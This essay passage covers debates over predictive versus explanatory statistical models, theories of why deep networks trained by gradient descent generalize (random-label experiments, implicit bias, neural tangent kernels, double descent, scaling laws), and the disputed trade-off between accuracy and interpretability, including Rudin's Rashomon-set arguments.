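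Vapnik argued that imitation is the easier problem, and that it allows guarantees from a limited number of examples without assuming that the true function belongs to the family. He advised never solving a more general problem as an intermediate step towards the one at hand. In a 2006 afterword to *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, he connected this approach with instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe reality. The argument is strong when the only goal is to predict data from the same source, but it doesn't cover distribution shift.

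Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig took up the same issue in relation to models of language. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that researchers who fit statistical models to language defined success as approximating unanalyzed data, a notion he called new in the history of science. He imagined doing physics by filming what happens outside his window and analyzing the films statistically. This might predict the next movement of the leaves better than any physicist could, he said, but physicists would not care, because they are not trying to do that. They study balls on frictionless planes, which never occur in nature, because such cases reveal the principles at work.

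Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, whose title refers to Breiman. He pointed to the success of statistical methods in search, speech recognition and translation, and argued that accurately modeling the facts is as much a part of science as explaining them. In 1957 Chomsky had argued that statistical models could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig countered that Fernando Pereira had since trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and that it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

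Pereira's result refutes a claim about what statistical models can do, but it doesn't explain why people's languages have the grammars they have, which is what Chomsky wanted to know. Norvig accepted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting each one, but thought people can still gain insight from where the model succeeds and fails and how quickly it learns. So Norvig and Chomsky disagreed less about the facts than about which questions a science of language has to answer.

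### How a false model can predict better than a true one

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separated the two aims that these disputes kept mixing. She uses "explaining" to mean testing a theory about causes and "predicting" to mean producing values for new cases. Explaining requires a function that matches the causal theory, but a researcher who wants to predict may use any function that predicts well, even one that contradicts a theory known to be right.

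The reason is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error, which correspond here to squared bias and variance. Researchers who want to explain try above all to remove bias. Those who want to predict care only about the sum of the two errors, so they may accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

The simplest case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the truth is

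y = βx + noise

where x averages zero and the noise has variance σ². One forecaster knows this form and estimates β from n examples. Another leaves x out and always predicts zero. Neither can predict the noise. Beyond that, their average squared errors are:

- leaving x out: β² × variance of x
- estimating β: about σ²/n

The cost of leaving x out is simply the average square of the missing term βx. For the other forecaster, the estimate of β misses the true value by an average squared amount of about σ²/(n × variance of x). Each prediction multiplies that miss by x, so averaging over new cases brings in a factor equal to the variance of x, which cancels and leaves σ²/n. The false model therefore predicts better whenever

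β² × variance of x < σ²/n.

Suppose β is 0.2, x has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and there are 50 examples. Leaving x out adds 0.04 to the error and estimating β adds 0.08, so the total errors are 4.04 and 4.08. The two errors are equal at 100 examples, and with more than that the true form predicts better. Shmueli gives a general condition for regressions with many variables. A model that omits some true variables can predict better when the data are very noisy, the omitted effects are small, the variables are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

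If x causes y, it would be a mistake to conclude from the simpler model's better score that x has no effect, since raising x by one unit in each of a million people would raise their combined y by 200,000. The example counts against Breiman's assumption that a model that predicts better also resembles nature more closely, at least when the difference in accuracy is small and the data are limited. It doesn't favor opaque models either, because the false model that predicts better here is the simpler one.

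In larger problems, too, a variable may help explain an outcome without improving predictions of it. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in predicting its customers' ratings. One of the winning teams tried adding information about the films, such as their actors and directors. These attributes surely explain some of people's taste, but adding them did not make a well-tuned model that already used the ratings more accurate.

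Shmueli argued that an accurate predictive model, even an opaque one, is useful to scientists as a benchmark. If it predicts far better than their best theory, there is something left to discover. She and a colleague searched 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals and found 52 that made predictive claims with data. Only seven of those built or tested predictions properly. She recommended treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and reporting both.

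### Judgments twenty years later

In 2021 the journal *Observational Studies* reprinted Breiman's paper with new commentaries. By then machine learning had become a normal part of statistics. In *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, Mentch and Hooker (2021) reported that their students were puzzled that anyone had ever found the paper controversial. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to Its Roots* (2021), by a Cambridge statistician, calls the boundary between the cultures very blurry, if it still exists, and puts more weight on whether analysts start from a real problem or a favorite technique. But *Remembering Leo Breiman*, a tribute by someone who knew him, calls the attitude of the 2001 paper unfortunate and quotes Cox with approval.

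Mentch and Hooker accepted much of Breiman's program but recommended against his method for measuring the importance of variables. The method shuffles the values of one variable, which breaks its connection with the others and creates cases that never occur. In their own data on the autumn migration of tree swallows, shuffling the daily temperature would have produced very warm December days and chilly August ones. The random forest's errors on such days mostly reflect how it extrapolates. They found that the method tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, and the two that Breiman singled out for hepatitis were highly correlated. This objection weakens his finding less than his method, because he also tested each variable alone.

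Mentch and Hooker also reported that, in noisy problems, adding columns of random numbers to the inputs can make a random forest more accurate, apparently because the columns limit how closely it fits the noise. A statistical test will then correctly show that these columns improve prediction, although they have nothing to do with the subject. Mentch and Hooker concluded that predictive accuracy measures a property of the algorithm and need not reflect any process in the world, which makes the question Breiman disliked, about the model for the data, essential again.

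In *The Two Cultures: Statistics and Machine Learning in Science*, Kass (2021) thought that Breiman had made timely observations but analyzed them badly. Kass considered it appropriate in much of business and technology to assume that new cases resemble the test cases, but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where lasting results are those that people confirm in different but related situations. He also thought it unfair to demand that a data model represent nature's mechanism. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used a model of word counts, which they acknowledged was approximate, to study 12 of the *Federalist* papers that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written. They checked at length how the model's flaws might affect the answer, and found decisive evidence that Madison wrote ten of the papers and strong evidence that he wrote the other two.

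But a transparent mechanism can mislead as badly as a black box. *Returning to Its Roots* describes an early Oxford study of COVID-19 that used a standard model of how infections spread. The researchers assumed that only 0.1% of the population was at risk of severe disease, although data from China and Italy already contradicted that figure, and concluded that half of Britain might have been infected by March 19, 2020. They made the error Breiman had warned about, which is to mistake a conclusion about the model for one about the world.

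The most fundamental criticism came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) wrote that he had first taken Breiman's paper to contrast models that describe data with models of how nature produces them. On rereading it, he decided that both cultures describe data, one interpretably and the other not, and that neither is causal. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The probability of a storm given a low reading therefore differs from the probability given that somebody has forced the reading down. No amount of data on readings and storms can determine the second probability without an experiment or an assumption about causes, whether the model is a linear regression or a random forest.

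Pearl nevertheless saw a use for opaque models. He wrote that once a causal model has established which quantities to estimate, people can safely leave the estimation to algorithms that nobody can interpret. Simulations by Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, suggest that "safely" is too strong. Bradic and Zhu generated data in which the recorded variables accounted for who received a treatment, so the causal assumptions held, and used random forests to estimate the treatment's average effect. Intervals designed to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so in 94% of runs with two background variables and 6,000 cases. In a different setup with 200 variables, they did so in 18.5% of runs with 1,000 cases but only 0.1% with 6,000, because the extra data made the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value.

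## Why gradient descent works, from the 2017 dispute to 2026

Participants in the dispute over prediction assumed that fitting a flexible model to data can produce accurate predictions. For large neural networks, classical theory gave two reasons to doubt this. The networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they should fit the noise along with the pattern. Their loss is also not convex, meaning it isn't shaped like a bowl as it was for the spring, so going downhill may not lead to the lowest point.

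One extra parameter in the spring model is enough to destroy the bowl. Let the model multiply the load by a and then by b, so that y = abx. On the same two examples, the loss becomes

L(a, b) = 2.5(ab − 2)²

The loss is zero at a = 1, b = 2 and also at a = −1, b = −2. The point a = b = 0 is halfway between these two fits, and the loss there is 10. The slope is also zero there, because changing either parameter has no effect while the other is zero. Gradient descent never moves if it starts exactly at this point, and if it starts nearby, it moves away slowly before speeding up.

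A network with millions of parameters might have very many points where gradient descent can stall, including local minima with error far above the lowest achievable. The hardness theorems imply that no fast training method works on every data set. Yet gradient descent usually brings the training error of a large network close to zero, and the network often predicts new cases well.

### Training on random labels

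Researchers usually explained good generalization by saying that something limits a model's capacity to fit arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They replaced every label with one drawn at random, so that an image gave no clue to its label, and then trained standard networks without changing the optimizer or its settings. The table gives accuracies for runs without any explicit measure against overfitting; guessing would get 10% right.

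| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

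The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

Classical guarantees bound a model's error on new cases by its training error plus a term for the capacity of the model's family. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best member of the family can match labels chosen by coin tosses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For these networks it must be close to 1, which makes the guarantee empty. The same problem affects any term that depends only on the family and the number of examples, because its value is the same for true and random labels. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test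 accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Such a term would have to be large enough to cover the 90-point gap, so it can't explain why the gap with true labels is small.

Explicit measures against overfitting don't explain why the networks do well on new images. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet such measures raised accuracy more, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even without them the network did far better than guessing, which would achieve 0.1%. With two of these measures in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

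Zhang and colleagues found that training stayed easy even when there was nothing to learn, and concluded that whatever makes training easy cannot be what makes the result generalize. Defenders of opaque models therefore cannot cite trainability as evidence that the models will be accurate on new cases.

### The dispute of December 2017

A year later, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper with Benjamin Recht, one of Zhang's co-authors. In his speech, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that the field had accumulated tricks that work well in practice but people understand very poorly.

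Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, found the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He added that demanding theory first had already done harm. Because neural networks had no guarantee of convergence, he said, the field abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

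LeCun's examples support using a method before anyone understands it. James Watt was right to improve the steam engine without waiting for Sadi Carnot's theory. But in each example a useful theory did arrive later. Thermodynamics, for instance, gave engineers the highest efficiency that any heat engine can reach between two given temperatures. So the examples do not show that people can do without understanding, and LeCun did not claim this. He called understanding a good thing and urged Rahimi to work on it.

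The list also contains only successes. Rahimi had pointed out that alchemists believed in curing diseases with leeches, a practice that likewise came before any theory. Nobody had properly tested leeches, but Watt's customers could see that his engines pumped water. That test justified the early use of the engine, not the historical pattern of practice preceding theory. The pattern also has exceptions. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced any.

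LeCun's point about the abandoned decade is stronger, but it concerns which methods researchers should study, not when a hospital or court should rely on them. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) makes a less comforting comparison, to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. A cipher can pass every test its designer thinks of and then fail when an attacker tries something new.

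Rahimi narrowed the disagreement in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up progress, and he thought that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems", so that newcomers could learn in small pieces what experts like LeCun knew from long practice. In a later talk and paper, described in the news report *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed removing an algorithm's parts one at a time to see whether it still works. Zhang and colleagues had done much the same when they switched off the measures against overfitting.

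### Choosing among perfect fits

One simple theorem of this kind explains how gradient descent can generalize with more parameters than examples. Suppose that one apple and two pears cost 5 dollars, and somebody wants to learn both prices from this single receipt. The model is

cost = w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears

With one example and two parameters, infinitely many pairs of prices fit perfectly, among them (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The squared loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its slope is

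2 × (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The slope is a multiple of the input (1, 2) whatever the error, so every step moves the prices along that direction. If both prices start at zero and the step size is 0.05, they move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), approaching (1, 2).

This fit, (1, 2), has the smallest norm of all the perfect fits. The norm is the length of the arrow from (0, 0) to the parameters. It is √5, or about 2.2, for (1, 2), compared with about 3.2 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). Every other perfect fit is (1, 2) plus some multiple t of (2, −1), which leaves the total on the receipt the same. Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, the squared norm is 5 + 5t² by Pythagoras's theorem, which is smallest when t is zero.

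The preference for small prices comes from the procedure and its starting point, not from the loss. From (2, −1), the same steps would lead to (3, 1). Researchers call this kind of preference implicit bias, the part of a method's inductive bias that training introduces without anyone writing it into the loss.

The argument extends to any number of examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so parameters that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. If none of the inputs is itself a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm of any solution. Finding it requires only the similarities between pairs of examples, as in a kernel method. Zhang and colleagues solved the equations directly for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their solution fitted the training data perfectly and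 misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits, without any measure against overfitting.

But the smallest-norm fit may be wrong, since the shop may well charge 3 dollars for an apple and 1 for a pear. The fit also depends on the units. If the receipt counts pears in pairs, the input is (1, 1) and the smallest-norm fit is (2.5, 2.5), so a single pear costs 1.25 dollars instead of 2. The bias toward small norms helps only when the inputs are encoded in a way that suits the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard transformation of the digit images halved the test error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. They concluded that small norms explain only a very small part of why models generalize.

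### Very wide networks

Unlike the receipt model, a network is not linear in its parameters. But in 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that an extremely wide network can behave during training as if it were linear. Simon, Kunin and colleagues use this as one of their main examples of progress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

The reason is that each unit in a wide network needs to change very little to change the output. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by 100, the square root of 10,000. To raise the output by 1, each contribution need only rise by 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. As the number of units grows, this change shrinks towards zero. Over such small changes a curve is nearly straight, so the output depends almost linearly on the parameters.

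The squared loss is then a bowl again in the region that matters, and gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights. The trained network is equivalent to kernel regression with a particular measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes, at the start of training, when each parameter changes a little. Two inputs count as similar if adjusting the parameters moves their outputs together. This theory answers the puzzle of the non-convex loss by showing that, with enough units, a perfect fit lies close to a typical random starting point.

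In this regime, which researchers call lazy, the hidden units barely change, so the network never learns new features of its inputs. If the sum is divided by 10,000 instead of 100, each contribution has to change by 1, and the units must change substantially. Simon and colleagues note that the theory of lazy training often overstates how much data real networks need, and Zhao warns that a theorem about lazy training may explain convergence but not feature learning.

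An experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues shows both regimes in one network. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that mattered. Multiplying it by 30 instead left the weights almost unchanged, although the loss still fell. Mathematicians have solved only special cases of the first, richer regime. The lazy theory may still apply to part of current practice, since there is evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) is close to linear.

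### Past the point of a perfect fit

Textbooks used to plot test error against the number of parameters as a U-shaped curve. Models with too few parameters miss the pattern, and those with too many fit the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to models with more parameters. They used random features, the method for which Rahimi and Recht had received their award. It amounts to a network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the last layer.

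On 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error showed a pattern called double descent. It first followed the U-shaped curve and peaked at 10,000 features, the smallest number that allowed a perfect fit. A model of that size had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

Implicit bias explains the peak. Suppose noise has raised a training example's label by 0.5, and the model's only feature is 0.1 for that example. A perfect fit then needs a spurious weight of 5, which causes large errors wherever the feature is large. If we add a second feature with the value 1, the smallest-norm fit absorbs the same noise with weights of about 0.05 and 0.5. At the peak there is only one perfect fit, even if its weights are very large, but beyond it there are more and more to choose from. Belkin and colleagues confirmed that the norm of the fit was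 largest at the peak and fell beyond it.

They found the same shape in small neural networks and in Breiman's random forests, so extra parameters can be harmless in other models too. They also estimated that fitting ImageNet perfectly may take about a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had. If so, the old U-shaped curve still applies to those networks.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* goes further and argues that double descent hardly matters in practice, because the usual measures against overfitting remove it and it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. The paper says the same of grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but begins to generalize only much later, because this happens mostly on small artificial problems. It recommends using such phenomena to test broad theories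 instead of explaining each one separately. Double descent has already served as such a test, since it refuted the textbook rule that a model with no training error will usually generalize poorly and supported the explanation by small norms.

### Regularities in training

The most useful regularities so far are ones that nobody has derived. Within a family of networks, test loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. In its simplest form the law is

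loss = A × n^(−α)

where n is one of these quantities and A and α are constants fitted to past training runs. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the loss by about 0.79. Simon and colleagues report that nobody can reliably calculate α in advance for realistic cases, and that the reason for the power law is still unknown. A scaling law is thus itself a data-fitted model. It can predict the loss of a larger network, but extrapolating it carries the same risk as using the spring model for a heavier load.

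Theory has got further with step size. The spring's loss, 2.5(w − 2)², has a curvature of 5, so its slope rises by 5 for each unit of w. On a bowl with curvature c, a step size above 2/c makes each step overshoot the bottom and land farther from it than it started. The limit for the spring is 2/5, or 0.4, which is why a step size of 0.5 failed earlier.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with a fixed step size η, using the full data set at every step, and measured the largest curvature of the loss. The curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. On a quadratic loss, any further rise would make training diverge. In a network, the parameters start to oscillate, and the oscillations push them back towards regions of lower curvature. Later theories of this effect closely predict the path the parameters take in experiments. There is still no quantitative explanation of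 why the curvature rises in the first place.

Theory has also reduced the computation needed to choose the step size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width so that training still changes its features however wide it is. With their scaling, called the maximal update parameterization, the best step size for a small network is also nearly the best for a large one of the same design. Engineers can therefore tune the small network and use its step size for the large one.

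### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a theory that they call learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. They want it to start from first principles and to predict averages and other coarse quantities, much as the gas laws give the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. They offer five lines of evidence:

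1. Some simplified networks are exactly solvable, such as those that are linear in their inputs or in their parameters.
2. Networks become simpler in certain limits, above all that of infinite width.
3. Simple empirical laws describe overall quantities, such as the test loss and the curvature.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of step size, width and other settings, and in some cases remove the need to tune them.
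5. Different networks behave alike. Two image generators of different designs, for example, produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

Nobody has derived the scaling laws that hold for networks in use, and the exact solutions concern networks that nobody uses. The similarity between networks is a reason to expect a common explanation, but it doesn't supply one. A well-known example, the growing resemblance between the internal states of vision and language models, also depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

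Simon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no such theory. They reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that the field is now much larger, and that other sciences also took decades. They accept that a full theory of language models is far off, but expect partial theories to be useful sooner, as the rules for step size already are. Some critics think the field really needs a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues agree that it needs both. They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do, but think it more likely that people and AI will make the breakthroughs together. They add that a theory people can follow would help people oversee AI systems.

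*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on an online forum, calls the last of these answers the weakest. Its main criticism is that the applications are too poor to justify such a confident title. The reviewer argues that most results in the field explain what experiments had already shown, with the notable exception of the rule for scaling settings with width. Even that rule, the reviewer adds, can be found by experiment or from toy models, and engineers told the reviewer that such theories had not helped them with large language models. The review concludes that there will probably be some theory, but that its usefulness and breadth remain unproven.

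The criticism fairly describes the present state of the theory. Simon and colleagues themselves write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science", more than eight years after Rahimi's speech. But a theory that accounts for known facts has some value if it does so quantitatively and with few assumptions, as with the curvature that settles at 2/η. When a reader suggested that the failures of theory point towards a theory of data, the reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown this in 2016. Any account of generalization has to refer to what the network is learning, because the same network generalizes from one set of labels and not from another.

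### Opacity of the learning process

Stein and Raidl doubt that theory can ever make training fully understandable. Their term "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's "training-opacity", because it covers everything people fail to understand about how the weights develop. Simon and colleagues agree that lack of access isn't the obstacle, since researchers can record every weight at every step.

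Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to feedback between the weights and to sensitivity to the starting weights and the data. In one study, changing only the range of the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see reversed a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Because training depends on these properties, they suspect that some of the opacity cannot be removed.

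This is compatible with a learning mechanics. The weather is also sensitive to small disturbances, yet climate scientists can predict its averages. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right coarse level of description, and the rules for step size have already replaced some guesswork with calculation. Researchers will probably remain unable to forecast individual weights, or a single prediction, without running the training.

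A good theory of training could still strengthen the case for using an opaque model. A test on held-out cases measures accuracy on data from one source, but knowing the implicit bias may help predict what the model will do on other data. For example, if we know that gradient descent found the smallest-norm prices, we know that its price for a single pear is a guess that depends on the units.

But such a theory would not by itself explain what one trained model computes. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they leave those questions to researchers who examine the internals of trained networks. *Quick Paper Review* is blunter and sees no hope that learning mechanics will help us understand the algorithms that any particular network has learned. The theorem about smallest norms, for example, holds for every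 set of receipts, so it doesn't specify any prices.

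## How the accuracy–interpretability trade-off was drawn and denied

People who want to follow a model's calculation can use a model simple enough to read, without waiting for a theory of deep learning. Many researchers believe that such models are less accurate. If they are right, good predictions require opaque models, and that would be a reason to use them that neither universality nor trainability provides.

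### DARPA's chart

The best-known picture of this belief comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. On August 10, 2016, it invited proposals for a four-year program on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate.

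The next day Gunning (2016), who managed the program, showed applicants the same idea as a chart, in slides with the same title. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate, opaque end, decision trees are at the opposite end, and families such as random forests and Bayesian belief nets are in between. The axes have no units, and the chart is labeled "notional".

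The chart was meant to show that DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain and still accurate. The agency planned to fund work on networks with recognizable internal features, on better interpretable models, and on methods that experiment with a black box and fit a readable approximation to it, so it thought the tension might be reducible. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart and wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" such a tension.

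### Rudin's objections

In 2019, Rudin used the chart as her main example of what she called the myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She pointed out that it was not based on data and that neither axis had a defined measure. The chart looks like the result of running several algorithms on one fixed data set, but such a result would depend heavily on which algorithms were chosen. She asked whether it would be fair to compare CART, Breiman's decision tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

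The chart is labeled "notional," which means it isn't a measurement. These objections show that it is not evidence for a trade-off, but a trade-off may still exist.

Rudin's more interesting objection is that the chart gives a static picture of an iterative process. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions. In this project, interpretability therefore led to significantly better predictions.

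This is one project, described by a participant, and no second team tried the same work with opaque models. Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors her team found were sparse models, meaning models with few terms. But anyone can train an opaque model on the repaired data, so the project is better evidence for using an interpretable model during the work than for keeping one at the end.

She also noted that a model can be less accurate in use than in tests. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The accuracy lost by requiring so many entries would show up in a test on forms as staff fill them in, but not in a test on carefully checked forms.

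### What the trade-off claims

One version of the trade-off is a theorem. Suppose that every model in a simple family S also belongs to a larger family B, as every short decision tree belongs to the family of trees of any size. Write R(f) for the average loss on all cases from the source, as before. Then

lowest R in B ≤ lowest R in S

because the best simple model is itself a member of B. This holds for every source of data, but it compares the best members of the two families, and nobody has those. People have the models that training produced, whose errors also include estimation error and optimization error.

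Suppose an opaque family has the smaller approximation error but needs more data, and that training finds the best fit in both families.

| | Opaque family | Simple family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximation error | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Estimation error | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total excess error | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Estimation error with ten times the data | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Total with ten times the data | 0.027 | 0.042 |

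The simple model has the lower total error at first. If estimation error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the two models have the same total error, 0.048, at 2.5 times the original data, and the simple model is worse beyond that. If estimation error falls only as 1/√n, the order changes at 6.25 times the original data. Two researchers with different amounts of data can therefore study the same problem, report opposite results about the trade-off, and both be right for the data they had.

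With unlimited data, the opaque family's advantage shrinks to 0.02, the difference between the approximation errors. If the simple family contains the best possible predictor, that difference disappears, and the simple model need never be less accurate. The example also assumes that the larger family has the larger estimation error. Double descent showed that this isn't always true, possibly because training favors well-behaved functions among the many that fit the data. An opaque model could then be more accurate even with little data.

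Optimization error can make simple models look worse than they are. To find a good logical model, such as a short tree or a list of if-then rules, Rudin proposes minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size is the number of conditions or rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the true minimum is computationally hard, and CART doesn't attempt it. It adds conditions one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most at that moment.

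This can fail. Suppose patients react badly to a drug if exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of them, independently of the other. A third measurement matches the outcome in 55% of cases. Neither gene alone helps predict the reaction, so CART splits first on the third measurement, after which neither gene alone improves the prediction. If the tree is limited to two tests per patient, CART's tree is right 55% of the time, while a tree that tests both genes is always right.

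An algorithm called CORELS solves Rudin's problem exactly for lists of rules. On arrest records from a Florida county, it found the best list, which has three rules, in less than a minute. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses such results to argue that Breiman was grading CART rather than trees in general when he gave decision trees a B for prediction. She adds that he could hardly have done otherwise with the computers of his time.

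### Large Rashomon sets

Rudin also uses Breiman's Rashomon effect against his Occam dilemma, the supposed conflict between accuracy and simplicity. She argues that if very many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this argument precise. For a family F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model f in F with

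training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in F + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family's models that belong to this set. Suppose a family has 100,000 models and 1% of them are near-best on new cases. If the simple models were a random sample of the family, the chance that 526 of them included no near-best model would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%. Keeping the chance that low would take 5,156 simple models if the ratio were 0.1%, and 104 if it were 5%.

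If the simple family does contain a near-best model, an analyst can ignore the large family and train on the simple one. Let γ be the margin that defines "near-best" on new cases, and count each error as 1. With probability at least 1 − ε,

lowest training error in the simple family ≤ lowest true error in the large family + γ + √(log(1/ε) / 2n)

For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 0.015. A model chosen from a small family can also overfit only slightly, so its training error is a good estimate of its error on new cases.

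Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial. Real simple models resemble one another, so they can all fail on the same problem. For example, no sum of one-variable curves can represent the effect of two drugs that are harmful only in combination. A large family may contain millions of models that capture this interaction accurately, but none of them is such a sum.

A further theorem therefore drops the random sample and assumes instead that every near-best complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that moving a distance δ changes the loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. If many separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, it contains at least that many simple models.

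This result depends heavily on the assumption about distance, which implies that even the best complex model has a simple neighbor whose loss is at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is small, an accurate simple model exists however few near-best models there are. A larger Rashomon set helps because simple models can then be farther apart and some will still fall inside it. Whether they are close enough together depends on the problem. Short lists of rules about single pixels, for example, are unlikely to be close to any good classifier of photographs.

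Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check directly whether the near-best models on new cases include a simple one, but they suggest an indirect sign. If several very different methods are about equally accurate on a data set, its Rashomon set may well be large, and a demanding search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. This is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find one.

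### Noise

Why would so many models be nearly as good as the best? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute it to randomness in the labels. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model misclassifies a share e of cases, and chance then flips each label with probability ρ. The model now appears wrong when it was right and the label flipped, or when it was wrong and the label did not flip:

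new error = (1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If two models have errors of 5% and 10%, randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises their errors to 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so with a margin of 4 points the worse model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simplicity, which also runs through the analyst's choices:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. For a model with error e this variance is e(1 − e), so in the example it rises from 0.048 to 0.177 for the better model.
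2. Higher variance widens the gap between training error and error on new cases. The main term in their bound on this gap grows with the square root of the variance, so a rise like this one would nearly double it.
3. The analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler family. On four real data sets, the tree depth that did best in such tests fell as the researchers flipped more labels.
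4. Near-best models make up a larger share of the simpler family. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain conditions and found the same pattern in 19 data sets with trees or linear models.

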